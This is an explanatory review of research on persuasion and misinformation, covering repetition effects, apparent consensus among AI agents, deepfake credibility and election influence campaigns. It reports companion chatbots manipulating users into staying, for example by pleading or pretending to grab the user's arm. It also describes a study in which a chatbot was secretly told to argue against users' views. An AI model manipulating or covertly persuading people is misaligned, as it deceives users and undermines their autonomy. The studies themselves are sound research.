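| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
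| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages after the hint. The average after a neutral goodbye was a quarter of a message, so even a few messages would be a large multiple of it. Time spent rose about sixfold, to a little over a minute and a half.

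Curiosity explained much of the hint's success, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as people told the chatbot off. Others stayed to be polite. Guilt didn't account for any of the effects. In 75.4% of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

Needy replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop. The average was 45.6 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70.0 after the plea and 73.8 after the imaginary grab, but only 43.0 after the hint. People did rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but this didn't make them want to leave. The most effective reply was also the least emotional, as it only suggested that the user would miss something.

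Staying in a chat for an extra minute doesn't show that a person's beliefs have changed, and people have little reason to feel guilty about leaving a companion they have known for 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, but they didn't compare the pleas across conversation lengths. A person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find a plea much harder to ignore.

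### How repetition makes a claim seem true

Repetition can persuade people without adding emotion or reasons. People rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the original experiment, published by Lynn Hasher and colleagues in 1977. College students rated 60 statements across three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements reappeared in later sessions and others appeared only once, and the students came to rate the repeated ones as more likely to be true. Many later experiments use a shorter version in which people read a list of statements and then rate a mix of old and new ones. If the experimenter randomly chooses which statements to repeat, a consistent difference in ratings must come from the repetition.

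The usual explanation is fluency, which is how easily the mind processes a statement. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people take that ease as a sign that it is true. This rule is often sensible because in ordinary life people probably hear a true statement more often than any particular false one. It fails when someone repeats a falsehood on purpose.

*CogBias* (2026), a paper on similar biases in language models, cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues that put the effect at 0.50 standard deviations. Its estimates range from about 0.39 to 0.53, depending on the method of comparison. This is a moderate effect for repetition, which adds no information, but many of the experiments used trivia that participants had little reason to care about.

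The gains shrink quickly. In 2021 Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber reported showing people trivia statements up to 27 times. Ratings kept rising, but the second encounter produced the largest increase and the curve was roughly logarithmic, like the one for the number of claims in a conversation. On such a curve, someone who sees a claim twenty times gets

1 / log₂(20) ≈ 23%

of the total gain from the second encounter alone. The effect also fades. Emma Henderson and colleagues found that it was smaller a month after the first exposure than on the same day, though still present.

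Knowing the facts gives surprisingly little protection against repetition. In a 2015 study, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that participants rated repeated statements as more true even when the statements contradicted what they knew, such as the claim that a sari is a pleated skirt worn by Scots. People apparently don't always consult their knowledge when a sentence feels familiar. In 2018, Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found that repetition did not increase belief in the claim that the Earth is a perfect square. But a single earlier exposure made false news headlines more believable, including headlines labeled as disputed by fact-checkers.

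Warning people about the effect helps somewhat. Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg told participants about it and asked them to avoid it. This made no significant difference in their first experiment. In the second, they added reminders and checked that people had understood, and the effect shrank but didn't disappear. A single notice on a social media site would probably reduce it less.

### From a believed claim to a changed opinion

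Participants in illusory truth experiments judge whether a statement is true, while those in persuasion experiments usually report how much they support a policy or candidate. A change in belief needn't change support much. A woman who keeps reading that a transport tax would raise bus fares may come to believe it and still support the tax because she cares more about clean air.

One simple model treats an attitude as a sum of beliefs, with each belief weighted by how much it matters to the person. Suppose that complete confidence in the claim about fares would lower this woman's support by 10 points more than complete disbelief would. If repetition raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, her support falls by only

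0.10 × 10 = 1 point

Repeating a claim about something she cares about more, such as her children's safety, could have a much larger effect even if it increased her belief by the same amount.

Repetition may affect belief in opinions differently from belief in facts. Riesthuis and Woods (2023) found that repetition made opinion statements seem truer when people had first sorted them by topic, but not when people had first identified them as opinions. Repeating a whole argument also gives people more time to object to it. In a 1979 experiment by Cacioppo and Petty, students agreed more with a persuasive message when they heard it three times instead of once, but their agreement fell when they heard it five times.

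Repetition can also make people like things more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* points out that most illusory truth experiments measure only judgments of truth, so they can't show whether repetition affects those judgments in particular or makes statements seem better in general. If the effect is general, hearing a candidate's name often could help the candidate without convincing anyone of a new fact. Belief can also affect what people do without changing their attitudes. The same paper cites research by Pennycook and others in which people were more willing to share statements they had seen before, apparently because the statements seemed more accurate.

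### Repeated persuasion by AI

There is very little evidence on how people respond to repeated AI-made claims. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* tested repetition on a simulated social network, but its users were language models, and the results depended on which model was used. It is reasonable to infer from older work that AI-written claims become more believable when repeated, as other claims do, because the fluency explanation doesn't depend on who wrote a sentence.

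Researchers have tested persuasion repeated on separate occasions, which differs from repeating one claim. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (title shortened) is a 2026 field experiment with 3,160 people who used a chatbot platform built for the study. After four weeks of getting used to the platform, some participants spent eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, while others had one with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The second chatbot was told to do this only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, for example in a conversation about the economy.

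The secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some users of the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the two effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

The comparison favours the open conversation, since its effect had no time to fade. In the earlier experiments with GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, the open conversation would still have an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations, four times that of eight weeks of hints. The more important difference is probably that a chatbot which must stay unnoticed can't set out twenty claims about universal basic income to someone who has asked for a recipe. The study is good evidence that secrecy limits persuasion, but weak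 evidence about the effect of seeing the same argument every day.

### Many accounts that seem to agree

A campaign can make a claim familiar by posting it twenty times from one account or once from each of twenty accounts, but using twenty accounts also suggests that many people have reached the same view. People can follow a group because they take its members' agreement as evidence, which psychologists call informational influence, or because they want to fit in, which psychologists call normative influence.

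Agreement can be very good evidence. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. When all three agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If the second and third advisers copy the first, the chance is still 70%. Someone who runs twenty fake accounts benefits because readers trust them as much as they would trust twenty independent people.

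In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) came close to isolating the effect of the number of AI agents. They had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents, keeping the content the same. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents shifted opinions 0.51 points towards their side on the study's rating scale, while opinions moved 0.16 points away after discussion with one agent. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. When the agents agreed with the participant, five made opinions more extreme than three did.

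People felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, but didn't find them more informative. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique. Song and colleagues think five agents may have pushed so hard that people resisted. That is possible, but with only about 30 people in each group, the difference between three agents and five could easily be noise.

On questions with a right answer, agreement between AI advisers seems to have more influence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions, such as a stranger's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants made a guess, saw advice from one, three or five AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They relied too heavily on the advice when the models largely agreed, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure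 to conform. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. The amount of agreement varied naturally from case to case, so the cases with high agreement may have differed in other ways.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports mixed results from older experiments on conformity to robots. People conformed to a group of robots in one experiment but not in another, and in a third, children conformed but adults mostly resisted. The same paper describes an experiment in which watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. An operator with many accounts could easily stage such an exchange.

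In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people joined groups with different proportions of AI agents, and each group had to settle on shared descriptions. When the proportion of AI agents was high, people still adopted the group's description but reported agreeing with it less. They were drawn to wording close to the group's norm and put off by wording they thought came from an AI. A campaign that fakes a majority might therefore silence people or change what they say in public without changing what they think.

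Visible disagreement can attract more attention than agreement. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) randomly varied the comments, all written by real people, that Facebook users saw beneath advertisements. Advertisements with an opposing comment drew more interactions and link clicks than those with a supportive one. An operator who wanted attention might therefore get more of it by faking an argument than by faking a consensus, although clicks don't measure persuasion and one or two comments fall far short of an apparent majority.

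*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of coordinated AI agents could infiltrate online communities and fabricate consensus. This is a forecast, and the experiments above don't test it directly. Song's participants knew they were talking to AI, so they had good reason to treat five agreeing agents as one source. People who mistook the agents for five strangers wouldn't have that reason, so informational influence might add to the social pressure.

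A direct test would use accounts that participants believe are human and would vary the number of accounts separately from the number of posts. One group might see a claim once, another twenty times from one account, and a third once from each of twenty accounts. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of repetition, and any further change in the third would come from apparent agreement. Researchers would need to measure belief in the claim and support for the policy, then measure both again after a month. They would also have to tell participants about the deception afterwards, which makes the experiment hard to run on a real social network.

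## Experiments on realistic and crude fakes

Suppose a fake video shows a council leader admitting that money from a new transport tax will go to his brother's firm. A resident who watches it may notice that it is fake (detection), may come to believe that he made the admission (belief), and may change her opinion of him or of the tax (attitude change). One outcome doesn't determine the others. She might suspect the footage and still decide that he is corrupt, or accept it as genuine and still support the tax.

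### Can people spot a fake?

People mostly can't recognize fakes made with current video generators. *DF26* (2026) presents 2,691 videos of people speaking in public, made with seven recent generators. Viewers identified 52.6% of these fakes, little better than guessing, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in two other sets.

Live conversation is harder to fake. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people talked to AI agents on video, and 80.5% said afterwards that they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI. They most often mentioned unnatural movement and the voice. The 80.5% figure may be too high, because the researchers asked how long it took people to realise, which assumes that they did.

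Warnings give people limited help in spotting deepfakes. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports an experiment in which people watched four real videos and one deepfake. Without a warning, they were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only real videos. When the researchers warned them that at least one video was fake, 21.6% picked out the deepfake alone, and nearly half wrongly chose more than one video. Only a little over half of the participants can have picked a single video, so around 40% of those people were right, compared with the 20% expected from picking one video at random.

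A more lifelike format can also make a fake easier to detect. Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, found that people could tell real political speeches from fabricated ones more easily on video than in transcripts. They also note that telling fake speeches from real ones is different from disbelieving the fakes. A viewer who gives real speeches a 95% chance of being genuine and fake ones a 70% chance can distinguish them to some extent, but still believes most of the fakes.

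### Video against text

The best evidence on belief and attitudes comes from real videos. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 72 clips on 7,609 Americans in spring 2021. Two-thirds of the clips were political advertisements, and the rest were popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned each person to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or see nothing. They measured belief with questions such as whether Senator Bernie Sanders had really said that public college should be free, and attitudes with questions such as whether it should be free.

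The table gives the advantage of video over the transcript, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, video's advantage over transcripts in agreement would be 2 to 3 points. The largest advantage in agreement for any of the 72 clips was smaller than the smallest advantage in belief. The transcripts alone raised agreement by 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips, so about half of the videos' effect on agreement came from their words.

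Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that a well-written article would have done better than a transcript, which would further reduce the advantage of video. On social media, that advantage could be larger, because people may stop for a video but scroll past a page of text.

This pattern seems to hold for AI-generated video. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a foreign policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone, and a short text. The video shifted policy preferences about as much as the long text alone and marginally less than the text with images. All three shifted preferences more than the short text. This resembles the results on chatbots, in which the amount of material mattered a good deal, though neither the video nor the text was presented as a record of real events.

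### The same scandal in several formats

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested deception directly in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes the experiments. The researchers made deepfakes with a professional actor and tested 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. For some, the researchers added an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit with an impersonator. Others saw an ordinary attack advertisement or no extra item.

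The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. If the researchers divided people evenly among the six groups, the margin of error on the difference between video and text is about 4 percentage points, so a large advantage for video is unlikely. The video lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the audio and text did, but the difference wasn't significant. The video didn't lower opinions of her significantly more than the attack advertisement did either.

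In a second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% identified a fake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. The clips also differed in quality and setting, so the content may not explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that realism can only help a political fake so much, because the claims that would cause the biggest scandal are also the ones people are most likely to doubt.

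Homemade fakes gave similar results. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade deepfakes with synthetic audio and text in an experiment with 443 people. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the invented scandals involved two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The deepfakes gave some people false memories of the scandals and in some cases cut voting intention by up to 20%, but they weren't consistently more effective than text.

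A fake may not need synthetic footage. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims about the disappearance of flight MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, using text, AI-generated images or real video taken out of context. The misused real video could be more persuasive than the AI images. This gives some support to the idea that realism persuades, since real footage is fully realistic, but it gives little reason to fear better AI generators in particular.

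All these fakes are now old. Barari and colleagues made theirs in 2020, and Hameleers and van der Meer ran their experiment in December 2023. No published experiment appears to have repeated the Warren test with 2026 generators. Viewers who can no longer see flaws might believe a fake video more often than the same story in text. But Wittenberg and colleagues' results with real videos suggest that attitudes would still change much less than belief.

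### When viewers know that the video is fake

If a fake worked only by seeming genuine, telling people beforehand that it was fake should remove its influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, an invented local official confessed to taking a bribe. In the third, an invented vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". For comparison, the researchers filmed real versions with the same scripts and falsely put the same warning on some of them.

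The table shows the share of people who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Real video, no warning | – | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Fake with the warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video with the warning | – | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Video with the confession drowned out | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |

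The warning removed a large part of the fake's influence, but roughly half of viewers still relied on the video. Even among people who saw a warning and then said that the video was a deepfake, 45% to 54% relied on it to find the person guilty.

A less worrying explanation is that participants may have treated the confession as part of a story, since the official doesn't exist. Someone watching a crime film can likewise call a character guilty without believing that anyone committed a crime. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant mentioned such confusion in their written answers. The people who accepted the warning also seem to include some who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake, and it was reasonable for them to give the confession some weight.

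Without a warning, the fake video influenced people about as much as the real one (see the rows for real videos). With a warning, the fake had less influence than the real video, perhaps because its flaws helped people accept that it was fake. Most people who correctly judged a flagged video to be fake cited something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and fewer cited the warning. The groups were small, and the test for this pattern wasn't significant in the second experiment, so the results only hint that realism matters more once people have a reason to look for flaws.

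Spearing, Norgard and colleagues ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, for *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). In a deepfake video, a witness accused an invented politician, Christian Whittaker, of a hit-and-run. A warning about the deepfake made people believe less strongly that he was guilty, but those who read it still believed it more strongly than people who hadn't seen the video.

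In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The video was equally realistic in both versions, but the witness's reputation affected judgements of guilt more than the warning did, accounting for about 10% of the variation compared with 6%. It did not affect whether people thought the video was fake. Combining the warning with the bad reputation reduced the video's influence by only about half, compared with the doctor version without a warning.

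A fake video can also damage a real politician's reputation when viewers doubt that it is genuine. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a week-long experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed a moderate politician, Sybrand Buma, attacking immigrants. Viewers found both much less believable than genuine videos, but their opinions of the politicians still fell, most of all among supporters. Fact-checks reduced belief further but did not repair the reputations. Among Americans, seeing the video twice did more damage without making it more believable, which fits the idea that repetition can change liking as well as belief. The damage had largely faded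 by the end of the week, and views on policy hadn't changed.

These videos had slight visual glitches and used voice actors, so they show that a fake can do some harm without being convincing. The warnings in the other two studies are weaker evidence of this, because a warning removes the belief that a video is authentic but leaves the face and voice just as lifelike. A cartoon of the same confession might have had much less influence on people who knew that both were invented.

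### Flaws and credibility

Realism might also affect people who never ask whether a video is genuine. If flaws make a video harder to process, its claims may seem less true, which would be the illusory truth effect in reverse. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with an educational video about viruses (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026).

In the first of the three experiments, with 333 people, a ghostly duplicate of the picture lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a 7-point scale and made the video feel much harder to process. In the second, with 355 people, none of the changes tested (a fainter ghost image, an echo or a one-second delay in the sound) significantly lowered credibility compared with the untouched video. The third, with 365 people, used deepfakes of the presenter's face, voice or both. Only the combination significantly reduced credibility, from 6.18 to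 5.64.

This is the best experimental case for realism as a cue in its own right, because every version had the same script. But Wegmann and colleagues found no evidence that ease of processing explains the effect. People found the full deepfake about as easy to process as the recording, and they learned as much from it. The measure was crude, though, since many participants pushed the slider to one end or the other.

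Suspicion is a simpler explanation. In the third experiment, 54% of people who saw the full deepfake thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% for the recording, and those who thought so gave lower credibility ratings. The credibility score was also an average of three ratings: accurate, authentic and believable. A viewer who notices a synthetic face should call the video less authentic, even if she accepts everything in it about measles. If that rating alone had changed, it would have needed to fall by

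3 × 0.54 ≈ 1.6 points

to produce the whole effect, which is possible for a video that half the audience thought was altered.

The drop of 0.54 points is about half a standard deviation. In Wittenberg and colleagues' study, video's advantage in changing attitudes was 31% to 39% of its advantage in belief. If the same ratio applied here, visible flaws would reduce a fake's persuasive effect by 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, or 4 to 5 points on the 100-point scale used above. This is only a rough guide because the two studies measured different things, but an effect of that size would be large enough to matter.

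Spearing and colleagues' first experiment offers some further support. They gave the fake witness either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British participants to trust the Indian accent less. Instead, participants thought the Indian-accented version was less likely to be fake and judged Whittaker guiltier after watching it. The researchers suggest that listeners can hear the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is familiar. The accent may also have changed what participants thought of the witness, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

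### What viewers look for

People judge a video by more than the picture, as their own explanations show. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) reports a July 2022 experiment in which 601 Americans watched either a real video of Pelosi or one of three deepfakes, then wrote down their thoughts. The researchers deliberately didn't mention credibility. In the plausible fake, Pelosi called for the two parties to come closer together. In the implausible ones, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents.

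Of the people who saw the plausible fake, 69.6% accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% for the implausible ones. Viewers who had doubts gave these reasons:

| Reason for doubt | Plausible fake | Implausible fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pelosi seemed insincere | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| The video looked or sounded artificial | 15.6% | 41.8% |
| The views didn't match hers | 5.8% | 47.1% |

The middle row is the most surprising, because the researchers made all three fakes from the same footage with the same technique. People apparently look for bad lip movements and odd voices when a statement is out of character, but overlook them when it sounds right. Many people who doubted the plausible fake thought the real Pelosi was saying things she didn't mean. One wrote that she seemed to be speaking "under duress", so even a strange performance didn't necessarily make people suspect AI.

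How realistic a fake looks therefore depends partly on its content. If a study finds that viewers' realism ratings predict whether they believe a fake, the reason may be that people rate a fake as more realistic when they already believe it.

### When realism should matter

The evidence suggests that realism matters less for political persuasion than people fear. Text deceived as many people as video did, and videos damaged reputations even when viewers didn't believe them. But flaws do make fakes less credible, and nobody seems to have compared how crude and polished versions of the same fake, from the same source, affect attitudes. The experiments fit a small effect of realism better than no effect.

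Realism should matter most when the footage is the only evidence. A viewer who sees a video of an explosion in an unfamiliar city can't check it against what she already knows, as she could with a video of a familiar politician, and trusted outlets may not have reported on it yet. Visible flaws would then be her best reason for doubt. Realism should also matter when the target denies the event. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, found that politicians could gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake, but that these denials were less believable when the evidence was a video than when it was a text report. A politician could presumably dismiss an obviously crude video as easily as a text report.

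Realism should also matter when someone has to act at once. If a victim is about to transfer money, a fake has to withstand only a few minutes of scrutiny, as in the Hong Kong video-meeting fraud that *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes. A correction the next day would fix the victim's false beliefs but wouldn't recover the money.

Realism should matter much less when a fake confirms what viewers already think. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which people were less likely to spot a deepfake if they agreed with its content. Barari and colleagues found that partisans tended to reject genuine footage that embarrassed their side. For example, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats accepted a real clip of Barack Obama's hot-microphone remarks to the Russian president. But Hameleers and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in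 how they judged the Pelosi fakes.

Crude fakes also have a practical advantage. The Columbia Journalism Review article that called realism unimportant quotes the synthetic media expert Henry Ajder calling cruder manipulation "far more effective". The article takes this to mean that a polished look can undermine a fake's credibility, but Ajder's reasons are that cruder methods are quick and need less skill. His argument weakens as generators become cheap and easy to use.

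Open satire doesn't need realism, because the audience is supposed to know that the video is invented. It can still change minds, sometimes for the better. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* reports that funny deepfakes can reduce belief in misinformation.

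## Evidence from elections, influence campaigns and fraud

Outside the laboratory, investigators can often find out what a campaign produced, what it spent and roughly how many people it reached. They rarely learn whether it changed anyone's mind, because they have no comparable group of voters who didn't see the campaign.

At the height of Russia's operation during the 2016 US election, about 400 people at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, and researchers still debate what difference it made.

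An effect can be too small for polls to detect and still matter. Suppose a fake reaches 5% of voters and changes the vote of one in fifty of them. The share of all votes it changes is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would not detect an effect this small, even though the effect could decide a very close race.

### The case that fears are overstated

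Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected AI fakes to disrupt the elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that this didn't happen and that people had overestimated AI's influence from the start.

Simon and Altay first argue that voters are hard to persuade by any means. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. Yet a review of 40 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another study that Simon and Altay cite, about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were detectable but small.

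AI-made misinformation can do harm only if voters see it and it persuades them. AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but does little to help it reach voters, because their time is limited and they already see more political messages than they can absorb. Most people rely on a few news sources they trust. Those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to go looking for it, and they could already find plenty before AI.

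Simon and Altay largely agree with the Columbia Journalism Review article that called realism unimportant. They argue that a poor video from an old smartphone will have more impact if the BBC shares it than a polished video from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. They cite evidence that even the illusory truth effect disappears when people distrust the source, and conclude that AI can improve the content but can hardly make its source seem more trustworthy.

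That last step is the weakest. AI can't improve the BBC's reputation, but it can help a campaign imitate the BBC, or write enough articles to make an invented newspaper look real. In both cases, the campaign uses the quality of its output to pass as a trusted source.

### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception.

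Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, and no estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. Many campaigns didn't use AI. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk or unwell, and someone else cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 US election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content.

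Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the demand for misinformation. They argue that false stories succeed mainly with people who already agree with them and so don't need a convincing picture. This fits the laboratory finding that people are less likely to spot a deepfake when they agree with its content.

The counts show that political deception didn't need AI-made realism, but nobody measured the effects of crude or realistic fakes, so we can't conclude that they work equally well. WIRED's list also includes only the cases that someone noticed, and the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, though they point out that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, covering a longer period, has only 133 entries.

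The cost comparison works better for single items than for large campaigns. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one video, but a thousand videos at $300 each would cost $300,000. According to Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained*, Taiwan's intelligence agency reportedly counted over half a million China-linked posts containing AI-made or doctored material in early 2025. Hiring actors and editors for that many posts would be impractical. However, the count doesn't show how many people read the posts.

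The 2024 elections may also be a poor guide to later years. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI didn't cause the catastrophe some had feared in 2024, but they warn against taking this as a sign of stability.

### The 2026 midterms

Spending figures support that warning. US campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The 2024 total must therefore have been about $60,000 or less, so that year's quiet elections provide almost no evidence of what paid AI advertising can do.

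Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the 2026 AI-generated political advertisements. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of these advertisements placed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Spending averaged nearly half a million dollars per advertisement by early October, according to *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). Many of the advertisements didn't disclose that they used AI.

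Republicans then suffered heavy losses, and Javaid (2026) ran under the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The losses make a very large effect unlikely, but they don't show that the ads had no effect. A party can lose for many reasons, and nobody knows how its candidates would have done if they had spent the money on ordinary advertisements. The strategists' explanation is hard to assess for the same reason, and they may want to sell more AI advertisements.

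James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. About six months before the election, a Republican group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made videos mocking him. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. In another, he wears a dress and sings a 15-second parody of "Favorite Things".

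The videos look real, but the scenes are so absurd that few viewers can have mistaken them for recordings. The group seems to have wanted to ridicule Talarico more than to be believed. It paid six figures for the campaign built around the song, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), and news organisations then described the videos to their own readers for free. Better lip movements would not have helped the videos reach more people in either way. It probably did matter that Talarico was recognisable, since the joke depends on his face and voice, but an actor who looked like him or a good cartoon might have worked too. Neither the videos' reach nor his victory shows whether they had an effect, since he could have lost a point because of them and still won.

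Other campaigns have used imagery that nobody could mistake for a recording. In Indonesia's 2024 election, AI-generated cartoons made Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likeable, and he won the presidency. *Generative Propaganda*, a study based on interviews in India and Taiwan, found that Indian influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. They described their aim as persuasion, not deception, though propagandists have a reason to say that. The legal risk is real and would give them a reason to avoid realism even if it persuaded better, so the popularity of openly artificial material doesn't prove that realism is useless.

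Realistic fakes could also do harm without persuading anyone of a particular claim. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Josephine Walker (2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt genuine footage. This harm does depend on realism, because obviously fake videos give people little reason to doubt real ones.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

The best evidence on AI-written text in a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website in a Russian influence operation that posed as an American news outlet with fictional journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. On 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. Outsiders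 could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one that the article "adopts a cynical tone" towards the US government and NATO.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda* (a separate study from the interviews in India and Taiwan), analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects. Its output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as the baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase. The operators may also have changed other things, such as the number of staff, so AI may not be the only cause.

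Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults to find out whether the articles had become less convincing. They used ten articles from before the switch and ten from after it, all about the war in Ukraine. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older set did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a p-value of 0.513. The 95% interval calculated from those two numbers is about −0.02 to 0.05, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely.

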